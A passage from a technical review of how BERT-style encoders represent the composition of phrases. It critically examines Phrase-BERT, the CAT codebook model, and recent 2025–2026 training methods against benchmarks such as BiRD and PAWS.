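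### Phrase-BERT

Wang and colleagues took a similar approach in *Phrase-BERT*, also in 2021. They fine-tuned BERT on triplets of a phrase, a text that should be close to it and a text that should not. For "complete control", a paraphrasing model produced the close text, "full power of the system", under a rule against reusing content words. To make the distant text, they replaced one word of the phrase at random, giving "fluid control", and paraphrased the result as "no change to the water level". Other triplets started from a frequent phrase. The close text was a book passage in which the phrase had occurred, with the phrase masked, and the distant text was a random passage.

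With $p$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the vectors of the phrase, the related text and the unrelated text, each an average of last-layer token vectors, the loss is

$$J = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \lVert p - p^- \rVert + \lVert p - p^+ \rVert\right).$$

It reaches zero when the unrelated text is further from the phrase than the related text by at least 1.

The table gives the results. In the Turney test, the model chooses which of five words means the same as a two-word phrase, such as "pundit" for "learned person". Sentence-BERT is BERT with extra training on sentence pairs.

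| Model | BiRD, all pairs (correlation) | Turney (%) | Paraphrases, overlap controlled (%) | Short PAWS pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.560 | 37.8 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 0.444 | 42.6 | 60.1 | 50.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.687 | 51.8 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| Phrase-BERT | 0.688 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 58.9 |

Phrase-BERT produces better phrase vectors than BERT for most purposes, but these results are weak evidence of composition. It only matches Sentence-BERT on BiRD, although Sentence-BERT had no training on phrases. The triplets also mainly reward good word representations. "Complete control" and "fluid control" contain different words, so a model that averaged accurate word vectors could separate their paraphrases. No triplet contrasts a phrase with its own reversal, and Wang and colleagues did not report results on the AB-BA pairs.

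The short PAWS pairs are the best evidence for the paper's claim that Phrase-BERT relies on more than shared words, because both sentences in a pair have much the same words. Only the model trained on both kinds of triplet did better than chance on them. However, the scores of exactly 50.0% suggest that the other models' classifiers gave the same answer for every pair in a balanced test set, which would make the comparison uninformative.

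Phrase-BERT's advantage over BERT disappeared on a later test, where context helped BERT far more than the phrase training did. *PiC* (2022) introduced a dataset in which a model decides whether two noun phrases mean the same in a given sentence, such as "local circuit" and "community competitions" in a passage about a young fencer. Using cosine similarity, BERT scored 51.1% when it processed the phrases alone and 64.1% when it processed them in their sentences. *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?* lists Phrase-BERT at 63.4% on the same test. With a trained classifier, Phrase-BERT scored 66.1% and BERT 68.9%.

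### CAT's codebook

Huang and colleagues changed the network as well as the training. Their 2023 model, CAT ("compositionality-aware Transformer"), starts from BERT's design and adds two modules after the usual computation in each layer. It is based on the idea that a word's meaning consists of smaller units, which linguists call sememes. "Wife", for example, combines "family", "spouse" and "female".

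The first module takes a word's ordinary vector $h_{\text{cont}}$, the average of the vectors of its tokens, and breaks it into entries of a codebook. The codebook $E$ is a table of vectors that the model learns during pretraining, each with 768 numbers like the word vectors. An older technique, vector quantisation, replaces a vector with the single nearest entry. CAT instead scores every entry and keeps several:

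$$O = \operatorname{RMSNorm}\bigl(\operatorname{ReLU}(f(h_{\text{cont}} W_Q,\; E W_K))\bigr).$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $f$ measures how well the word matches each entry, for instance by cosine. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which removes entries that do not match, and RMSNorm rescales the rest. If "wife" had scores of 0.6 for "spouse", 0.5 for "female", 0.4 for "family" and -0.3 for "vehicle", the first three entries would remain and "vehicle" would drop out. The number of remaining entries can differ from word to word.

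The module then adds up the chosen entries, weighted by their scores, to form the compositional vector:

$$h_{\text{comp}} = O\,(E W_V).$$

The second module mixes this vector back in. For a text of $N$ words, it joins the $N$ compositional vectors and the $N$ ordinary ones into a sequence of length $2N$, runs attention over the sequence, and averages the two outputs for each word. The result, $h_{\text{mix}}$, is the input to the next layer. The CLS vector goes through the same steps.

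CAT therefore composes in a different sense from the one that phrase tests measure. Its codebook splits a word into units of meaning and sums them to rebuild the word. The sum does not represent order or the difference between a modifier and a head, so the codebook itself provides no way to combine "law" with "school". Attention, which BERT already has, still has to combine them.

### CAT's two pretraining tasks

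Huang and colleagues pretrained CAT from scratch on BERT's two tasks and two new ones. One of the new tasks, guided decomposition, teaches the model which sememes belong to a word, using OpenHowNet, a database with 3,152 sememes for 104,027 Chinese words and their English translations. The codebook in the last layer has one entry for each sememe, while the other layers have 1,000 entries without assigned meanings. The loss is the average weight on sememes that the database does not list for the word, plus a penalty on the total weight in all layers. The database covers only a small part of the pretraining vocabulary, so CAT has to generalise from those words to the rest.

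The other task, semantics composition, combines three aims:

- The compositional vector should be close to the ordinary one. The loss moves mainly the compositional vector, with a weight of only 0.1 on moving the ordinary one.
- The ordinary, compositional and mixed vectors should each be good enough to predict masked words and to tell whether one segment follows another.
- What remains after subtracting the compositional vector from the ordinary one should be useless for those same predictions.

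All three aims are based on ordinary vectors or BERT's own tasks. If masked-word prediction does not train an encoder to separate "law school" from "school law", training a compositional vector to imitate the encoder's ordinary vector adds no pressure to separate them.

### What CAT gained

Huang and colleagues lacked computing power, so they built CAT with four layers. They compared it with BERT and with four-layer versions of RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They fine-tuned every model on the Quora part of PAWS, which Yu and Ettinger had found unhelpful for phrases, and compared phrases by the cosine similarity of their CLS vectors. The table gives correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the share of swapped-word sentence pairs that each model correctly judged not to be paraphrases.

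| Model | BiRD, all pairs | AB-BA pairs | Swapped sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19.50 | 1.64 | 88.22 |
| RoBERTa | 20.32 | 3.21 | 89.06 |
| DistilBERT | 17.49 | 1.03 | 87.44 |
| CAT, ordinary vectors | 20.19 | 1.25 | 89.05 |
| CAT, compositional vectors | 34.44 | 7.19 | 90.33 |
| CAT, mixed vectors | 27.72 | 6.25 | 89.32 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 45.65 | 23.28 | Not tested |

The AB-BA results do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that CAT significantly outperforms the other encoders on tasks that need composition. A score of 7.19 on this scale is a correlation of 0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the ratings. With 410 pairs, a model whose similarities were unrelated to the ratings would usually score between -10 and 10. All six encoder results are inside that range, so the order of the models may be due to chance. They are also far below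 the best pretrained BERT vector that Yu and Ettinger found (20) and the best one after sentiment training (39), though those were the highest of many settings.

CAT's gain on the full BiRD set is real, but it is evidence about word content. Even the best CAT vectors score 34.44, well below the 56 that averaged GloVe vectors reach. BERT's score of 19.50 is unusually low, since Wang and colleagues got 44.4 by averaging the pretrained model's tokens, so CAT improves on a weak baseline and a weak read-out. The improvement may come from training the codebook on sememes, which gave CAT information about word meanings that BERT did not have. Huang and colleagues do not report a run without the sememe labels, which would test this.

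The fine-tuning method is also unclear. The main text describes a frozen encoder with a small trained network on top, but the appendix describes updating all the parameters. If the encoder was frozen, PAWS training could not have changed its CLS vectors.

ChatGPT's 23.28 is the only AB-BA score in the table that is clearly above chance. The model could probably have scored higher, because Huang and colleagues used a free browser extension and asked for scores for 20 pairs at a time. In *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?*, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.719 on almost the whole BiRD set with one pair per request, compared with the 0.4565 in the table. Both results are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current chat systems.

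On the swapped sentences, CAT's mixed vectors beat BERT by 1.1 points, and its compositional vectors beat BERT by 2.1. Since the score counts only non-paraphrases, both gains could come from answering "no" slightly more often. Accuracy on the paraphrases in the same dataset would show whether this is the case, but Huang and colleagues do not report it.

They also present four tests of generalisation to new data, in which the mixed vectors beat BERT by 1.83 points on average. The models train on one kind of text and are tested on another, going from long film reviews by viewers to short ones by critics, from phone conversations to letters, from music reviews to video reviews, and from sentence pairs in one source of captions to pairs in another. None of these tests holds out combinations of known words, so a model can do better by coping with a change of style. In the caption test, every model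 scored higher on the supposedly harder new source than on its training source. CAT's lead of 3.09 points on a reading test with distracting sentences is also evidence of resistance to noise rather than of composition.

A learner that composes should need fewer training examples. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of training data for two sentiment tasks and found no consistent advantage for CAT.

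On average, the new modules reduce performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, if at all. CAT's mixed vectors averaged 76.16 on GLUE, against 76.07 for BERT, while the compositional vectors alone averaged 73.48. Differences on individual tasks were larger. The mixed vectors gained 8 points on judging grammaticality and 5 on ordinary Quora pairs, but lost about 4 on MultiNLI. Without the grammaticality task, BERT would be ahead of the mixed vectors by 0.9 points. The MultiNLI loss is stronger evidence against the claim than the average is for it, because one would hope to see the benefit of better composition in sentence inference.

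### Training methods of 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on training encoders aims to improve classification and retrieval. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that next-word prediction followed by masked-word prediction works better than masked-word prediction alone. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) trains encoders to detect which tokens a small generator has replaced, and adds a task in which the model reconstructs text from the edges of a gap. An older encoder, SpanBERT, also learned to predict every token of a hidden span from the tokens at the span's boundaries. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SpanBERT scored only 0.258 on BiRD, below BERT, even though this training seems like good practice for phrases. The two models were tested with different read-outs, however.

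Some methods train on phrases more directly. Chanchani and Huang (2023), in *Composition-contrastive Learning for Sentence Embeddings*, trained encoders to place a text close to a combination of its phrases. This improved on earlier methods in tests of sentence similarity, though an encoder can do well on such tests using word content alone. If the combination is an average, the method also pulls a text towards a vector that does not depend on the order of its phrases. *Improving Multimodal Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings with Object-Phrase Alignment* (2025) matches phrases with the objects they describe in images.

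The most informative recent experiment is in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* by Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned a sentence encoder on 3.3 million pairs from WordNet and Wiktionary, each matching a term with a synonym or a definition. They then tested whether it ranked the right paraphrase of a noun phrase first among 4,000 candidates. A language model wrote half of the paraphrases and had to avoid the phrase's own words. The other half were made from these using rules, such as replacing the noun with a broader one.

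| Type of phrase | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | Red car | 33.2% | 40.3% |
| Subsective | Large ant | 22.9% | 27.9% |
| Relational | Electric car | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| Modal | Alleged thief | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Privative | Toy gun | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| All | | 23.5% | 23.4% |

The training improved results on phrases like "red car" but made them much worse on phrases like "electric car", so the total did not change. Mohr and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. They argue that the encoder can learn from synonyms and definitions that two expressions apply to the same things, but not that an electric car runs on electricity while a farm horse works on a farm. They conclude that each type of phrase needs its own kind of training data, which does not yet exist on a large scale for the last three types. They trained each version only once, so small differences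 in the table are uncertain, but the 16-point fall for relational phrases is too large to dismiss easily.

Their results on negation depended heavily on the training examples. Before fine-tuning, the encoder tended to place a term slightly closer to a negated definition than to the correct one, and its score for separating the two was 0.470, where guessing gives 0.5. Training on correct pairs alone raised the score to 0.528, while adding deliberately wrong definitions raised it to 0.984. The ranking of definitions for a term hardly changed. However, rules generated the wrong definitions in both the training data and the test, so the encoder may have learned to detect how those rules change the wording.

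An and Du (2026) tried to train for composition itself. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, they penalised small text generators when a learned function could not predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. The generators learned commands such as "jump twice" from scratch, with nonsense words mixed in, and the penalty made them more accurate on new, longer commands. But An and Du define the phrase vector as the average of its two parts' vectors. If all three vectors come from the same pass through the network, the learned function can predict the phrase's vector perfectly by averaging, so the penalty can reach zero without the network changing. Mohr and colleagues' definition of compositionality has a related problem because it requires only that some function predict phrase vectors from their parts.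 Their proof that such a function exists uses a lookup table, as Zadrozny's did.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, rewarded generators for correct final answers instead of training them to copy the target token by token. This improved results on several benchmarks, and they found that token-by-token training overfits frequent combinations. *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (2024) makes word vectors discrete, as CAT does, but uses a task that holds out combinations, which CAT's developers do not. On that task, a standard Transformer that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" fails on "jump twice".

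Researchers could use swapped examples to train encoders on word order, as Mohr and colleagues did with negation. This is already done for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A caption such as "The horse is eating the grass" becomes "The grass is eating the horse", and the model learns that the swapped caption doesn't match the image. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead exchanges words between captions of different images, because a swap within one caption often leaves its meaning intact. Noun phrases have the same problem. "School law" would be a good negative example for "law school", but "female adult" would be a bad one for "adult female". An encoder would need human ratings of reversed phrases to learn the difference, and the 410 pairs in BiRD are too few for both training and testing.
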